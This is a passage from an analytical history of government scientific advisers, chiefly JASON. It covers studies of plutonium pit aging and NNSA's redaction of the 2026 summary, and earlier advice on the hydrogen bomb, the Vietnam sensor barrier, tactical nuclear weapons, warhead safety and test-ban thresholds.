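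There is a good argument for letting the sponsor decide who reads the report. A program manager who expects a superior or a congressional committee to read it has a reason to show reviewers only what works, or never to invite them. Reviewers can also be blunter if they do not expect the press to quote them. The Freedom of Information Act's fifth exemption lets agencies withhold internal advice given before a decision, largely so that advisers will speak frankly.

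Privacy has a drawback: the manager can withhold a warning or quote only its reassuring parts. Privacy is easier to defend for briefings and drafts than for final conclusions. It is hardest to defend when Congress ordered the study, because Congress oversees the manager. Congress or one of its committees requested all three of JASON's main studies of aging plutonium.

### A hundred years, at least (2006)

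A pit is the plutonium core of a nuclear weapon's first stage, called the primary. Conventional explosives crush the pit and start a chain reaction, and the primary's energy then sets off the second stage. If the primary produces too little energy, the second stage fails completely.

Plutonium is radioactive, so a pit slowly changes in storage. The Federation of American Scientists' *Jason Releases Summary of Long-awaited Plutonium Aging Report* explains that about one in 30,000 atoms of plutonium-239 decays each year. That is only about 0.3 percent in a century, too little to matter by itself. But each decay knocks nearby atoms out of place and leaves a helium atom. Weapon scientists worried that the damage might eventually change the metal's crystal structure and crack it, or that the helium might form bubbles and weaken it.

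The country's pit factory, at Rocky Flats in Colorado, had shut down in 1989, so if pits were short-lived, the country would have had to build an expensive new factory. The Los Alamos and Livermore weapons laboratories had until September 30, 2006 to estimate how long the pits would last, and JASON reviewed their work. The review began with briefings in July 2004 and ran for about two years, much longer than an ordinary summer study.

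*Pit Lifetime* (Hemley, Meiron and colleagues, 2007), the unclassified version of JASON's report, describes three kinds of evidence. The laboratories had records of past underground nuclear tests that used pits of different ages. They had measured old plutonium, and plutonium that they had aged artificially by adding a faster-decaying isotope. They had also used computers to simulate how a primary would perform as its plutonium changed.

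The plutonium was resilient because many displaced atoms settle back into place. JASON found no sign of the swelling that radiation causes in some reactor materials. Older plutonium was stronger than new plutonium, but the laboratories had measured this while deforming it slowly under ordinary conditions, so JASON could not tell how much the difference mattered in the violent compression of a real explosion.

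JASON concluded that most types of primary "have credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years". For the others, the laboratories had proposed clear remedies or were already carrying them out. The laboratories estimated a lower minimum, 85 years for most pits, according to *Studies Show Plutonium Degradation in U.S. Nuclear Weapons Will Not Affect Reliability* (2006), from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). NNSA sent JASON's review to Congress and announced the review's conclusion on the same day.

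A pit's "minimum lifetime" is the age at which experts can no longer be confident in the weapon, although it might still work for decades. A primary's margin, M, is the amount by which its performance exceeds what the weapon needs, and the experts' estimate of that margin has an uncertainty, U. As the plutonium ages, M shrinks and U grows. The pit reaches its minimum lifetime, T, when M(T) = U(T).

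Suppose, with invented numbers, that M starts at 10 and U at 4, and that aging removes 0.05 from the margin each year. If the experts know that rate exactly, the lifetime is (10 − 4)/0.05, or 120 years. If the rate is uncertain by 0.05 a year, and the two uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, the lifetime falls to 84 years. The expected rate of aging is the same in both cases, so the 36-year difference comes entirely from uncertainty about the rate.

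A weapon that started with a margin of only 5 would reach its limit after 20 years, even if the rate were known exactly. Hemley and colleagues therefore treated the less durable types mainly as a problem of thin margins in new weapons. It also follows that research can lengthen or shorten a pit's official lifetime even if the pit itself has not changed.

JASON relied on the laboratories' data, as the engineering team in the missile defense case had relied on TRW's, but it had two years to question them. The laboratories also had some reason to prefer a shorter pit lifetime, which would have strengthened the case for a new factory, so their long estimate did not obviously serve their interests.

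### The 2019 letter

In 2018 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) adopted a plan to make at least 80 plutonium pits a year, 30 at Los Alamos and 50 at a new plant at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. Senate appropriators asked for a new JASON assessment of plutonium aging. In a cover letter to Congress, NNSA (2020) said the request was too broad for one summer. The agency, JASON and the committee's staff had agreed that JASON would write a short update first, with a full study to follow if it seemed necessary.

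JASON sent the update on November 23, 2019. One question it had to answer began "In addition to re-establishing a pit manufacturing capability" and asked what else could protect against aging. This wording presupposed new production. JASON listed several other measures, such as adjusting the gas that boosts a primary's yield and keeping a variety of weapon types so that one aging fault would not affect them all. It then urged that pit manufacturing "be re-established as expeditiously as possible", in parallel with more research.

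JASON made its recommendation as a precaution. It wrote that current assessments did "not indicate any impending issues for the stockpile". But the computer codes behind those assessments might be unreliable for old pits, and JASON thought that aging research had not been given enough priority over the previous decade. A new factory would also take a long time to build and staff, and JASON expected that even under the best circumstances the stockpile would eventually include some 80-year-old pits.

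Eighty years is less than both JASON's 100-year minimum and the laboratories' 85, so the letter did not withdraw the 2006 finding. Its public text also did not recommend any number of pits. In its cover letter, NNSA accepted JASON's findings and then, in the next paragraph, restated the goal of at least 80 pits a year. A hurried reader in Congress could easily have concluded that JASON had endorsed that figure.

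The plan was a year older than the letter, so the letter cannot have prompted it, but Liang (2026), in *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’*, reports that the letter became part of the plan's justification. Critics of the plan have tried to discount the letter. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* (2026) claims that JASON explicitly complained of too little time for a full study, but the letter's public text contains no such complaint. NNSA made the remark about scope, and JASON wrote only that it would need more information to judge the research program in detail.

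Spaulding and Asplund (2026), in *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits*, suggest that the urgency could be read as a rebuke to Los Alamos for neglecting aging research and its existing ability to make pits. JASON did criticize the lack of research, but its stated reason for manufacturing pits was the risk that aging might prove worse than expected. The critics have to address that reason.

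### The 2026 study

Congress ordered the full study in an appropriations act for 2024. In the summary, dated March 25, 2026, JASON reported that tests before 2010 had shown no degradation relevant to a weapon's performance. After 2010, some effects of aging began to appear, both in plutonium as old as the stockpile's and in artificially aged samples. These effects may not have been surprising, since a Livermore official had reported "no unexpected aging issues" up to the equivalent of 150 years, according to the Arms Control Association.

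NNSA responded in 2021 with a ten-year research plan. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Draft Pit Production PEIS* (2026), a draft environmental study of the production program, puts the plan's cost at more than $860 million through 2030. After the plan's first five years, JASON found that plutonium was changing gradually, but not enough to "call into question present weapons performance".

The word "present" is important because JASON expected updated estimates by 2030 if the research received enough money and attention. The summary does not give a lifetime for any type of pit. The best evidence should come from subcritical experiments, in which explosives compress plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. JASON wanted these experiments before 2030 if possible, and no later than 2035. A new accelerator called Scorpius is supposed to X-ray the plutonium during the experiments,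 but its schedule has slipped to 2033, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2025).

JASON also warned about some statistical studies of aging, especially those using historical data collected for other purposes. It wanted outside experts to review them rigorously before anyone used them for major decisions. The 2006 review had itself drawn partly on records of old nuclear tests. The summary does not identify the analyses that worried JASON or show whether they made the pits look better or worse.

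JASON again recommended establishing the production capability, but this time it wrote that the capability "may be needed to provide options to mitigate any future aging-related issues". That wording is much less urgent than "as expeditiously as possible".

### Why both sides cite JASON

Savannah River Site Watch, a group suing over the production plan, argued in *FOIA Document from NNSA* (2026) that pits can last 100 years or more and that the South Carolina plant should therefore wait. Nuclear Watch New Mexico concluded that there had been little, if any, change since 2006. Both claims go further than the new summary. JASON reported effects that it had not seen in 2006, and the summary gives no pit lifetime, so it does not confirm the earlier estimate.

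NNSA has gone too far in the other direction. Nuclear Watch New Mexico quotes the draft environmental study as stating that many aging pits "will have to be replaced with new ones in the coming years". None of JASON's three public texts supports that schedule. In 2021 Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, argued more carefully that the laboratory could prove neither that the old pits would fail nor that they would work, and that making new ones immediately would remove the problem. His argument is reasonable if new pits are cheap, but NNSA's working estimate for the Savannah River plant alone is $25 billion, according to Liang.

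The best argument for starting early is that replacing pits takes decades. At 80 pits a year, the United States would need about 46 years to make new ones for 3,700 warheads, roughly its current stockpile. The youngest existing pits are about 37 years old. If pits last 100 years, these will reach their limit around 2089, and production would have to begin by about 2043 to finish in time. If pits last 85 years, the laboratories' figure, production would have to begin by about 2028.

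The calculation is pessimistic about the old pits because it assumes that the country keeps every warhead and that every pit wears out at its minimum lifetime. But it shows how someone could accept every finding JASON has published and still want a factory fairly soon. It also weakens the case for quickly building a very large factory. At 205 pits a year, a rate Spaulding and Asplund mention, full replacement would take 18 years, and production could start around 2056 even with the 85-year figure.

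Aging may not be the main reason for the program. NNSA plans to put new pits in the W87-1, a warhead for the new Sentinel missile, according to the Office of Senator Warren. The government's reasons for wanting that warhead are separate from the question of how fast old plutonium ages. JASON's public findings support being able to make pits before the old ones wear out, but they do not show that the country needs 80 a year, or needs them by 2030.

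### The blacked-out summary

The public had until July 16, 2026, to comment on NNSA's production plan. On July 6, lawyers for Savannah River Site Watch and its fellow plaintiffs asked the agency to release the new JASON study before that deadline. Savannah River Site Watch says the agency did not respond.

On July 15, the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) made public NNSA's response to a Freedom of Information Act request. The agency had left the cover of JASON's study readable, including the title *Plutonium Aging: Executive Summary (Unclassified)*, but had blacked out all the text on the two pages that followed.

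NNSA marked each page "(b) (5)", citing the exemption for internal deliberations as its reason for withholding the text. The distribution notice on the cover listed "critical technology", another possible reason, but NNSA did not mark the text with an exemption for technical secrets.

The Union of Concerned Scientists pointed out that JASON's two earlier studies had public summaries. Dylan Spaulding, the group's senior scientist, asked whether NNSA was suppressing analysis that conflicted with its program. Spaulding added that if the study supported the agency, releasing it would seem to be in the agency's interest.

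On August 7, NNSA released the full text of the summary. Clements (2026), in *SRS Watch Files PEIS Comment on JASON Report*, attributes the release to the information requests and a threatened lawsuit. The comment period had closed three weeks earlier, but Clements still filed a comment on August 13. The day before the release, NNSA administrator Brandon Williams said that Los Alamos was speeding up work toward a target of 100 pits by December 2028 (Salem 2026, *Williams*).

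The text makes the original decision hard to defend. NNSA had blacked out even the opening statement that Congress had ordered the study, a fact that was already public. Three weeks later, it withheld only an email address on the cover. The reversal does not prove that the exemption was invalid, because an agency may release material that the law lets it withhold.

NNSA's motive for the redactions is less clear. It was asking Congress for billions of dollars, and the summary made one of its arguments somewhat less urgent. But the agency also withheld JASON's recommendation to establish production, which it could have quoted in its favor. A cautious records office that treats all advice as deliberative might have made the same redactions. According to *Once secret report on atomic weapons production released* (Fretwell, 2026), NNSA interprets the study differently from its critics.

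The critics' timeline is also open to doubt. Savannah River Site Watch believed that NNSA had held an unclassified summary since the end of 2025, but the summary is dated March 2026, and the Office of Senator Warren, in its letter, described NNSA as still waiting for the study in mid-December. However, the distribution notice on the cover is dated January 29, so a draft may have been in review by then.

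Whatever the motive, people had to comment on a huge program without the main independent study of one of its justifications. The U.S. Department of Energy's draft, published in April, has an appendix section on pit aging that describes NNSA's own research plan and does not mention JASON. The study shows little sign of influence from its sponsor, because JASON reached a conclusion that was awkward for that sponsor. NNSA interfered at publication instead, and it still withholds the full 2026 report. In 2006 NNSA had announced an equally awkward finding on the day the finding went to Congress, so the public's access depended on what the agency's leaders chose to do.

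### A committee that had to publish

Congress confronted a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s. The Atomic Energy Commission was then responsible for both promoting and regulating reactors. It got its advice on accidents from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a part-time panel of experts. Mazuzan and Walker's *Controlling the Atom* (1984) covers this period.

In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build the Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, between Detroit and Toledo. It was a fast breeder, a type that makes more fuel than it consumes, and engineers had little experience with how such a reactor would behave in an accident. In June the committee told the commission that it lacked the information to be sure the reactor could run safely at that site. The commission kept the report from the public and in August granted a construction permit, reasoning that the companies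 could resolve the open questions before they asked to operate the reactor.

The commission's position had some basis, since a construction permit does not allow a reactor to start operating. But a half-built plant creates pressure to finish it, and the people living nearby had no way to know what the commission's own advisers thought. Congress learned of the advisers' doubts from the testimony of one of the commissioners, Thomas Murray.

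In 1957 Congress made the committee a permanent statutory body in the Price-Anderson Act, which mainly dealt with insurance for reactor accidents. The act required the committee to review applications for power reactor licenses. Its report on each one had to go into the application's public record, except where classification prevented it.

The commission still appointed the committee's members, so it kept some influence over their likely conclusions. But it could no longer approve a reactor while hiding their doubts. Because each report belonged to a particular application, the commission also could not comply by releasing it years later, when the decision no longer mattered.

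Such a rule may make members less candid, because they have a reason to write vaguely if they know that a company's lawyers and its opponents will both quote them. Publication is also much easier for civilian reactors than for weapons. A similar rule for pits would leave most of a full report secret because of the exception for classified material. It would still have required publication of the two pages that NNSA blacked out, since they were unclassified.

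### What survives for historians

The most important part of a JASON study can be classified. In the 2019 letter, JASON stated that its formal findings and recommendation were in a classified appendix. NNSA and its critics have therefore spent years arguing over a public text that contains neither. JASON's preliminary reports from 2004 to 2006 on pits and the full version of the 2006 review are also classified.

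Outsiders often had to work to get the rest. In *JASON LEP Study*, Lewis (2009) posted an early copy of an unclassified summary that arms control specialists had been waiting for. The summary reported that aging and refurbishment had not increased the risk to certification of the deployed warheads. A JASON study of the Pentagon's fuel use became public after *Secrecy News*, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists, obtained a copy. The Los Alamos Study Group, a watchdog, lists the public documents in *JASON Defense Advisory Panel Reports and Plutonium Pit Aging Documents* and credits other outside groups for some of them, including the 2019 letter.

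This makes it risky to judge JASON by counting its published reports. Suppose the group wrote 50 reports that pleased their sponsors and 50 that did not, and the sponsors released 40 of the favorable reports and 10 of the unfavorable ones. A historian would see that 80 percent of the published reports were favorable and might wrongly conclude that the sponsors had captured JASON. Critics can create the opposite bias because they try harder to obtain reports they expect to embarrass an agency. If they succeed often enough, unwelcome findings will be overrepresented in the public record and JASON will look more independent than it is. Nobody outside the government can tell which bias is larger.

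The 2010 missile defense summary and the 2026 pit summary were both unwelcome, and either one is enough to show that independent challenge is possible, though not how often it happens. To judge how often, historians depend heavily on members' recollections, and members have reasons to remember themselves as independent. Their clearances also prevent them from describing many of the cases that would test whether they were.

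## What decision-makers did with the advice

An official can read a report and do the opposite, or do what it recommends for some other reason. Advice influences a decision only if the decision would have gone differently without it. Records from the time are the best evidence of that, and recollections from decades later are weaker evidence.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The Atomic Energy Commission then asked its General Advisory Committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build the "Super", a bomb that would get its energy mainly by fusing deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, chaired the committee. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on October 29 and 30, and none of them endorsed the proposal.

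The General Advisory Committee (1949) gave its technical account in the body of its report and its members' views on what to do in two signed statements attached to it. To make a hydrogen bomb, an ordinary atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, almost certainly with the help of tritium, another form of hydrogen that ignites more easily. Nobody knew whether this would work, and the committee saw no experiment short of a full test that could settle it. Many tests might be necessary before anyone found a workable design or could rule one out. But the members thought that an imaginative, concerted effort had a "better than even chance" of producing the weapon within five years.

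The Super would have no upper limit on its explosive energy, because its builders could keep adding cheap deuterium. But the area destroyed would grow more slowly than the energy, because the distance at which a blast destroys buildings increases roughly with the cube root of the energy released. A bomb with 100 times the energy damages about 22 times the area, and one with 1,000 times the energy damages about 100 times the area. The committee gave a range of 20 to 100 times the area. This slower growth helps explain why the members could not say whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than ordinary atomic bombs.

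In the same report, the members supported other work on nuclear weapons. They recommended studying how to expand the production of bomb material and doing more work on battlefield nuclear weapons. They also strongly favored "boosted" bombs, which use a little fusion to make fission more efficient.

The committee's objection to the Super was largely moral. A majority of six, including Oppenheimer, wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and should never be produced. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to build it. The committee also used some moral language in its technical account, warning that using the bomb would extend a policy of exterminating civilians. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* includes testimony from the 1954 hearing that ended with Oppenheimer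 losing his clearance. He conceded there that the majority's statement had opposed the whole program, not just a crash program.

Several of the committee's most important claims were about strategy. Both groups thought that the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate against a Soviet Super. The majority also thought that building a Super would not deter the Soviet Union from building its own. Physicists had no special authority on either point, and officials who feared a Soviet monopoly disagreed. Those officials could also read the better-than-even odds as a reason to start at once.

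The commissioners were divided too. In a memorandum printed in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*, they wrote that the question could not be "finally resolved within the Commission". The advisory committee met again in early December, and no member wished to change the advice. On January 31, 1950, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

The advice did not change the decision, though it may have delayed it by a few weeks. The committee had also asked the government to declassify enough about the Super for a public statement of policy. The report stayed secret until the 1970s, so nobody outside the government could use its arguments while they mattered.

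The committee's technical judgment was fairly good. The 1949 design did not work, and the weapon became practical only after Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a new approach in 1951. The United States tested it in November 1952, well within the five years. But the members were too relaxed about the Soviet Union. They thought it "by no means certain" that the Russians would have such a weapon within a decade, and the Russians tested one in 1955. Even so, the physicist Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee looked right in retrospect.

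### The Vietnam barrier, 1966

By 1966 many Jasons doubted that bombing North Vietnam was accomplishing anything. They offered, with help from former White House science adviser George Kistiakowsky, to spend the summer looking for an alternative, and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed. Seymour Deitchman of the Institute for Defense Analyses, who had just spent two years at the Pentagon organizing research for the war, worked with them. Deitchman recalled in *An Insider's Account* that he and five Jasons worked out the basic plan for a barrier in one afternoon, during a planning meeting at a girls' school in Massachusetts.

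The barrier had two parts. An obstacle to people on foot would run across Vietnam just below the zone that divided North from South. The other part was an obstacle to trucks on the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the network of supply routes through Laos. Aircraft would drop mines and battery-powered sensors along the trail. The sensors would pick up sounds and vibrations and send radio signals to aircraft overhead, which would relay them to a center that could call in air strikes.

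The scientists presented their results to McNamara on August 30. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Igloo White*, 47 Jasons and 20 analysts took part. JASON had only about 40 members, so the 47 probably includes other university scientists. The scientists told McNamara that the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South. They thought the barrier could perhaps be in place in about a year, using parts that were available or nearly so.

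McNamara may have wanted a barrier before the scientists proposed one. Air Force Magazine reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had already opposed the idea, saying it would take six or seven Army divisions to clear and secure the ground and up to 48 months to finish. According to the magazine, McNamara then asked the Jasons whether a barrier was feasible. Deitchman, however, remembered the Jasons choosing their own topics after talking to McNamara. Both accounts could be true if the scientists offered to help and McNamara steered them toward an idea he already liked.

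In early September, McNamara met some of the scientists at a house on Cape Cod to discuss possible North Vietnamese countermeasures. Deitchman recalled that they gave the barrier about a one-in-twenty chance of success, and that McNamara decided to risk it anyway. The Pentagon Papers put the expected cost at about $800 million a year. At those odds, one year of the barrier was worth its price if success would save more than $16 billion, and the war was costing roughly $20 billion a year. So the gamble was less foolish than it sounds, at least for the first year, but each further year without success made it a worse bet.

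The military never finished the barrier across Vietnam, but the sensors worked at Khe Sanh, a Marine base that North Vietnamese troops besieged in early 1968. The base's artillery officer had discussed the barrier plan with the scientists in 1966 and, according to Deitchman, knew exactly how to use the sensors to find enemy positions and direct fire onto them.

The results along the trail were much worse. The system cost around a billion dollars a year to run, by later estimates. The Air Force claimed to have destroyed or damaged more than 20,000 trucks in the dry season of 1970–71, but intelligence analysts heavily discounted that figure. North Vietnam still launched a major invasion of the South with tanks and heavy artillery in the spring of 1972.

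The scientists designed the system that McNamara ordered, which is strong evidence that their work mattered here. Their criticism of the bombing had less effect. When they briefed John McNaughton, one of McNamara's closest aides, on the failure of the war strategy, he complained that the data were too uncertain to show whether the strategy was winning. Deitchman took this to mean that the study had failed because it had not proved McNaughton right. The bombing of the North continued until 1968. The scientists had hoped that a barrier would reduce the pressure to bomb, but in Laos it mainly gave the bombers more targets.

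As with JASON's inventions in missile defense, the scientists now had a stake in a program that needed reviewing. They were honest about the odds, but McNamara would naturally have turned to these same people for a skeptical review. Deitchman carried McNamara's messages about the barrier to the American commander in Vietnam, and by the fall he was running the Pentagon's research program for the region. Branscomb recalled that most other Jasons could not see the work, so an official who wanted an independent judgment of the barrier would have had to find other scientists.

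### Tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam, 1967

In spring 1966 the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior Pentagon official say that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*. Dyson could not tell whether the official was joking. Three other Jasons, Steven Weinberg, Robert Gomer and Courtenay Wright, joined Dyson in studying the idea that summer.

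No agency had asked for this study. At the time, the Pentagon funded JASON's summer work as a block, and the group chose its topics with the department's agreement. Deitchman thought McNamara had probably welcomed this one, because some officers were talking about closing the mountain passes into Laos with "a few nukes". Under the later system, in which an agency orders each study separately, the four worried physicists behind it would have needed to find a sponsor first.

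In *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, Dyson, Gomer and colleagues (1967) mostly studied military effects. They spent three person-months on the work and called almost all their conclusions tentative. They concluded that the United States already had plenty of firepower but could not find the enemy. In one exercise, a plane's crew made eight flights over dozens of targets, including a tank company and a missile site, and spotted none of them. In war games, each nuclear strike caused about 100 casualties, but only because the players had committed large forces to pitched battles.

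Nuclear weapons could block forest trails by knocking down trees, but "a tree can only be blown down once". The report's illustrative guess was that one person could clear ten feet of trail a day. At that rate, 50,000 people would clear about 95 miles a day, or more than 2,800 miles in a month. Several hundred large bombs would therefore close the trails for weeks or months, but not for years. The United States would have needed about 3,000 nuclear weapons a year to replace its existing bombing of North Vietnam.

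American forces were much easier to hit because they were concentrated in 14 bases, which contained about 70 target areas. Dyson and colleagues calculated that about 100 small nuclear weapons, fired from the edges of the bases in one coordinated attack, would essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. They thought a few scattered attacks more likely, but one bomb at each of three bases could still kill about 5,000 troops, as many as were then dying in the war each year. If the Soviet Union supplied such weapons, the United States would have started an exchange in which it had far more to lose. Guerrillas elsewhere might want the weapons too.

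*Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* included evidence against its own conclusion. It said that American nuclear weapons could defeat North Vietnamese or Chinese troops who fought a large conventional battle. But Tannenwald (2003), in *Nuclear Weapons and the Vietnam War*, pointed out that the report ignored American war plans, in which a war with China was the main reason to use nuclear weapons. She also thought it unlikely that the Soviet Union would have given such weapons to guerrillas, since it kept tight control of them.

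Two insiders believed the study had a large effect. Deitchman heard no more talk of using nuclear weapons after returning to the Pentagon in the fall of 1966, and thought it reasonable to infer that McNamara had dismissed the idea. Gordon MacDonald, then executive vice president of the Institute for Defense Analyses, recalled that the report's grim picture greatly affected both McNamara and President Johnson, and was central to the disagreement with the Joint Chiefs that led to McNamara's resignation.

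Records from the time give these memories little support. The Joint Chiefs raised the possible use of nuclear weapons in southern China in May 1967, two months after the date on the report. In February 1968 their chairman asked commanders in the region whether nuclear weapons might be needed to save Khe Sanh, and War on the Rocks describes the planning that followed as having "new urgency". Deitchman could speak only for conversations in one part of the Pentagon, and he could not remember whether anyone mentioned the nuclear study when the scientists met McNamara. McNamara went straight to pages marked in advance, which were mostly about the barrier.

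McNamara also hardly needed persuading, since according to Tannenwald he had privately advised both Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first. McNamara later could not remember the report or a briefing on it, and he offered to resign largely because he was disillusioned with the war as a whole. This undercuts MacDonald's account. McNamara did allow that the study might have been useful, and Tannenwald suggests that it might have helped end loose talk. That is plausible, but nobody has produced a memo or meeting record that shows it.

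In *What is JASON?*, Weinberg wrote that he never learned whether the report had any effect, or even whether anyone had seriously considered using the weapons. He also admitted that the authors had expected to reach the conclusions they did, so a reader can learn little from the conclusions alone. The useful evidence is in the details, such as how rarely pilots found their targets.

Weinberg explained that he and his colleagues left out ethics because raising it would have "cast doubt on the impartiality" of the analysis. Members of the General Advisory Committee, by contrast, had openly put their names to their moral views in 1949. Leaving ethics out probably made the analysis more persuasive to military readers, but it also kept them from learning the writers' moral views, which they could reasonably have wanted to know.

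### The Drell panel and warhead safety, 1990

In the spring of 1990, the public learned that the nuclear weapons laboratories had warned about weapons already in service. The laboratories had recommended keeping a short-range missile called the SRAM-A off bombers kept loaded and ready on runways, and they wanted urgent changes to nuclear artillery shells in Europe. The House Armed Services Committee responded by appointing three physicists to review the safety of the whole arsenal. The chairman, Sidney Drell of Stanford, was a longtime JASON member. The other two were Charles Townes, who had helped found JASON, and John Foster, who had directed the Livermore laboratory and had been the Pentagon's research chief when the scientists briefed McNamara in 1966.

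The House Armed Services Committee published the findings of Drell, Foster and Townes in December 1990 as *Nuclear Weapons Safety*. An extract in *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) names the two main dangers as an accident that scattered plutonium and an accident that set off a nuclear explosion.

Plutonium could escape if a crash or fire set off the conventional explosives around a warhead's core. Weapon designers had developed an "insensitive" explosive that is much harder to set off by accident, but it is heavier for the same energy, and many warheads did not have it. A nuclear explosion could also occur if stray electricity from a fire or lightning reached the detonators. Newer weapons, unlike many older ones, had switches and barriers to block that electricity, and parts that would fail harmlessly in a fire before the switches gave way.

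A nuclear explosion was also possible without any electrical fault, if the explosives went off at a single point. The safety standard required the chance of a nuclear yield above the equivalent of four pounds of TNT to be no more than one in a million in such an accident. Showing by testing alone that a weapon met this standard would take about three million tests without a failure, since, as a rule of thumb, *n* such tests give 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. The United States has carried out little more than a thousand nuclear tests of every kind. Designers had to rely on calculation instead, and new three-dimensional computer models had shown that some warheads were less safe than their designers had believed.

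The panel also worried about the W88 warhead on the Navy's new Trident II missile. Several warheads sat in a ring around the missile's third-stage motor, whose propellant could detonate. The W88 did not use insensitive explosive, so if someone dropped the missile while loading it, the motor might set off the warheads. The Navy had accepted this design to save weight and give the missile more range.

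The government took the SRAM-A off the alert bombers in 1990, before the panel reported. Drell and colleagues listed the removal among the steps officials had already taken. The laboratories' warning and the publicity around it probably mattered more than the panel's report. In September 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert and withdrew the nuclear artillery shells from Europe. The Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* judged a few years later that most of the panel's concerns had gone away, largely because the government had retired the weapons. The panel had much less success with the W88 Trident warhead, which the government kept in service without a redesign.

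The panel's clearest contribution was to give Congress an authoritative public account of dangers that the weapons' owners had known about privately. Officials also used its findings to argue that fixing unsafe warheads required more nuclear tests, which some arms control supporters disliked. When Congress suspended testing in 1992, it allowed a limited number of further tests, mainly to make weapons safer, but the government never carried them out.

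Of these five cases, the Drell panel is the closest to a safety review of secret systems already in use. The military had thousands of the weapons in the field, so a defect could have killed people before the review was finished. The reviewers also answered to a committee that neither owned nor built the weapons. But the laboratories that had designed the weapons were already warning about their safety, an advantage that outside reviewers can't count on.

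### Very small nuclear tests, 1995

By 1995 the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and officials disagreed about how large an explosion, if any, it should allow. Some wanted a complete ban, while others wanted to permit "hydronuclear" tests, which release nuclear energy equivalent to at most a few pounds of TNT. Pentagon officials argued for tests of up to about 500 tons, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima explosion. The Department of Energy asked JASON what the United States could learn from tests of different sizes. Drell led the study, and the team included weapon designers from Los Alamos and Livermore.

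The answer depended on boosting, in which the chain reaction in the pit heats deuterium and tritium gas inside it. The gas fuses and releases a burst of neutrons that split much more plutonium. Without boosting, the primary is too weak to set off the second stage. A test that stops before boosting begins therefore leaves out the step designers most need to check.

JASON concluded that tests too small to start boosting had limited value. To keep a hydronuclear test small enough, designers would have to change the warhead so much that they would learn little about how the real one performed. Tests of about 500 tons could show the beginning of boosting, but they would add much to confidence in old weapons only if they continued indefinitely, which would defeat the purpose of the treaty. A short series before the ban took effect would not help much. JASON also had high confidence in the existing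 weapons, provided that the government paid for a strong program to inspect them and study how they aged.

JASON released an unclassified summary in early August. On August 11, President Clinton announced that the United States would seek a treaty banning nuclear explosions of any size. He added safeguards, including a well-funded research program at the weapons laboratories and the option of leaving the treaty if the country could no longer certify an important weapon without testing. Clinton signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

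There is good but not conclusive evidence that JASON's report influenced Clinton's decision to support a complete ban. The report answered the exact question that divided the government, and the decision followed within days. Weapon designers took part in the study, which made it harder for the Pentagon to dismiss the report as the work of arms control advocates. But other countries had objected to a treaty with a high limit, and France had come out for a complete ban the day before Clinton did. The laboratory directors had also assured Clinton that they could maintain the weapons without testing. JASON may have helped make those assurances possible, or Clinton might have reached the same decision without its report.

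The finding also suited the study's sponsor, since the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, favored a complete test ban. Drell and another team member, Garwin, had long supported limits on testing. Weinberg's admission about the Vietnam study is a reason to be wary here too. The main protection against bias was that designers who had spent their careers testing weapons signed the same conclusions.

### When officials followed the advice

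Advisers had their best chance when the government was divided, because advice is most useful to an official who already leans toward it and needs support against a rival. In 1995 the Energy Department could use JASON's finding against the Pentagon, and in 1966 McNamara could use a design by eminent scientists against the Joint Chiefs. But division was not enough in 1949, when the Atomic Energy Commission was split over the hydrogen bomb. The advisers lost because the Pentagon and influential members of Congress wanted the weapon and the president was worried about the Soviet Union.

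The Drell panel reported to members of Congress who controlled the military's money and could publish the findings themselves. The General Advisory Committee of 1949 had reported to the Atomic Energy Commission, and its request for a public explanation went nowhere. Congressional backing did not make the problem cheap to fix, however. Before the panel reported, the government had already begun keeping one type of missile off runway bombers, which cost little. It never adopted a new Trident warhead, which would have cost a great deal and might have shortened the missile's range.

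A narrow technical question helped in 1995 because the supporters of small tests had based their case on a technical benefit. Once JASON concluded that the benefit was small, those supporters had to dispute the physics or find another argument. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee answered a much broader question, and its opponents could accept all of its physics and still want the hydrogen bomb. The 1967 study addressed a deliberately narrow question, but there is little sign that the study changed any decision, probably because the officials who mattered already agreed with its conclusions.

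Five famous cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tended to occur together. Some of the advice may also have succeeded because it suited the decision-maker. McNamara took up the barrier, which had a one-in-twenty chance of working, but the bombing continued for two more years even though the same scientists had called it ineffective. The barrier gave him something new to try, while accepting their verdict on the bombing would have meant admitting that the existing strategy had failed.

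## How unwelcome advisers lose their clearances and contracts

An official who dislikes advice can usually ignore it, as Truman did in 1950. But the advisers will be back for the next decision, and they may take their case to Congress or a rival agency. To prevent that, the official has to cut off their access to secrets, decision-makers or money. Robert Oppenheimer lost his clearance in 1954, President Nixon ended the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in 1973, and the Pentagon let JASON's contract run out in 2019.

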